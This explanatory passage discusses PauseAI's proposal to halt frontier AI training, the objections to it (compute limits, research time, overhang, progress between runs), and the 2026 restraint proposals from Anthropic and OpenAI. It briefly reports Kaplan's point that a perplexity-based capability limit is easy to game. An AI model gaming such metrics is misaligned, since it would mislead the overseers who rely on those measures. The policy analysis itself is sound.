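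The figures stayed at about the 2023 level, although the new name suggests a limit that moves with the frontier. Despite the word "temporary", both versions also say that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment proves unsolvable.

PauseAI expects controlling chips to become less effective as training gets cheaper, and it suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and improving hardware. Those limits would be much more intrusive than supervising a few data centres. One participant in the online discussion *Is pausing AI possible* estimates that even a strictly enforced computation limit would slow AI development by a factor of only two to four, and doubts that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years.

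### Whether the time would be well spent

Meindertsma wants a pause mainly to give safety researchers more time. Some critics think a pause now would waste that time, because the same researchers could do far more once AI can help them. If AI tripled their output, a one-year pause then would produce as much research as a three-year pause today.

That is a good argument if the world can manage only one short pause. Meindertsma wants a pause that lasts as long as necessary, so he has less reason to save it for later. Waiting is also risky because AI that can speed up safety research can probably speed up the development of more powerful AI too. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) gives a different reply in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and wants companies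 to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

A related objection is that researchers need capable models to study. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that regulators could approve particular training runs if developers could assure their safety. This is somewhat circular, because researchers may need the larger model to learn how to make it safe. A better answer is that they could still study existing models, which by 2026 were far more capable than the ones they had in 2023.

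A pause could also be followed by a sudden jump if companies kept accumulating chips, because they could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this "overhang" by how far labs could quickly scale up their training computation. If the computation available for the largest run grew fourfold each year, the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. The effect on safety depends partly on whether progress then resumes at its old rate or catches up with where it would have been without the pause.

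PauseAI quotes the overhang objection from the AI researcher Nora Belrose and calls it a serious concern, but says there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware improvements and would not allow training to resume until developers knew how to build safe AI. Raising the limit in stages would also spread out the jump. Meindertsma makes none of these replies in the interview.

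The objection that has gained the most force since 2023 is that progress now depends less on individual training runs. Meindertsma himself argued against pre-deployment evaluation on the grounds that tools can give a finished model new abilities, but the same point counts against a pause that leaves finished models in use. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the delay. A long pause by every developer would do far more than a short one by a single company. Still, the estimate suggests that a pause would have to cover much of the research between training runs to give Meindertsma the time he wants.

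### What the companies proposed in 2026

By 2026, some of the companies Meindertsma wanted to restrain were also calling for restraint. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued for a "pause button" for the most advanced AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Anthropic wil 'pauzeknop' voor geavanceerde AI* (2026). But in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely.

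Amodei does want to slow down. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also planned to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a longer legal wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and he would let the government block internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. This power comes closest to what Meindertsma asked for, since officials could act before a dangerous model existed. But the government would need a reason to stop a run, whereas PauseAI's proposal would require the developer to show that the run was safe to start.

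On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A limit on total training computation would also cover reinforcement learning, but it would miss gains from better algorithms.

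Altman and Brockman agree with Meindertsma that safeguards should come before more capable AI, and they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But they want development to continue up to a limit, while he wants the largest training runs to stop first. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to labs that broke it.
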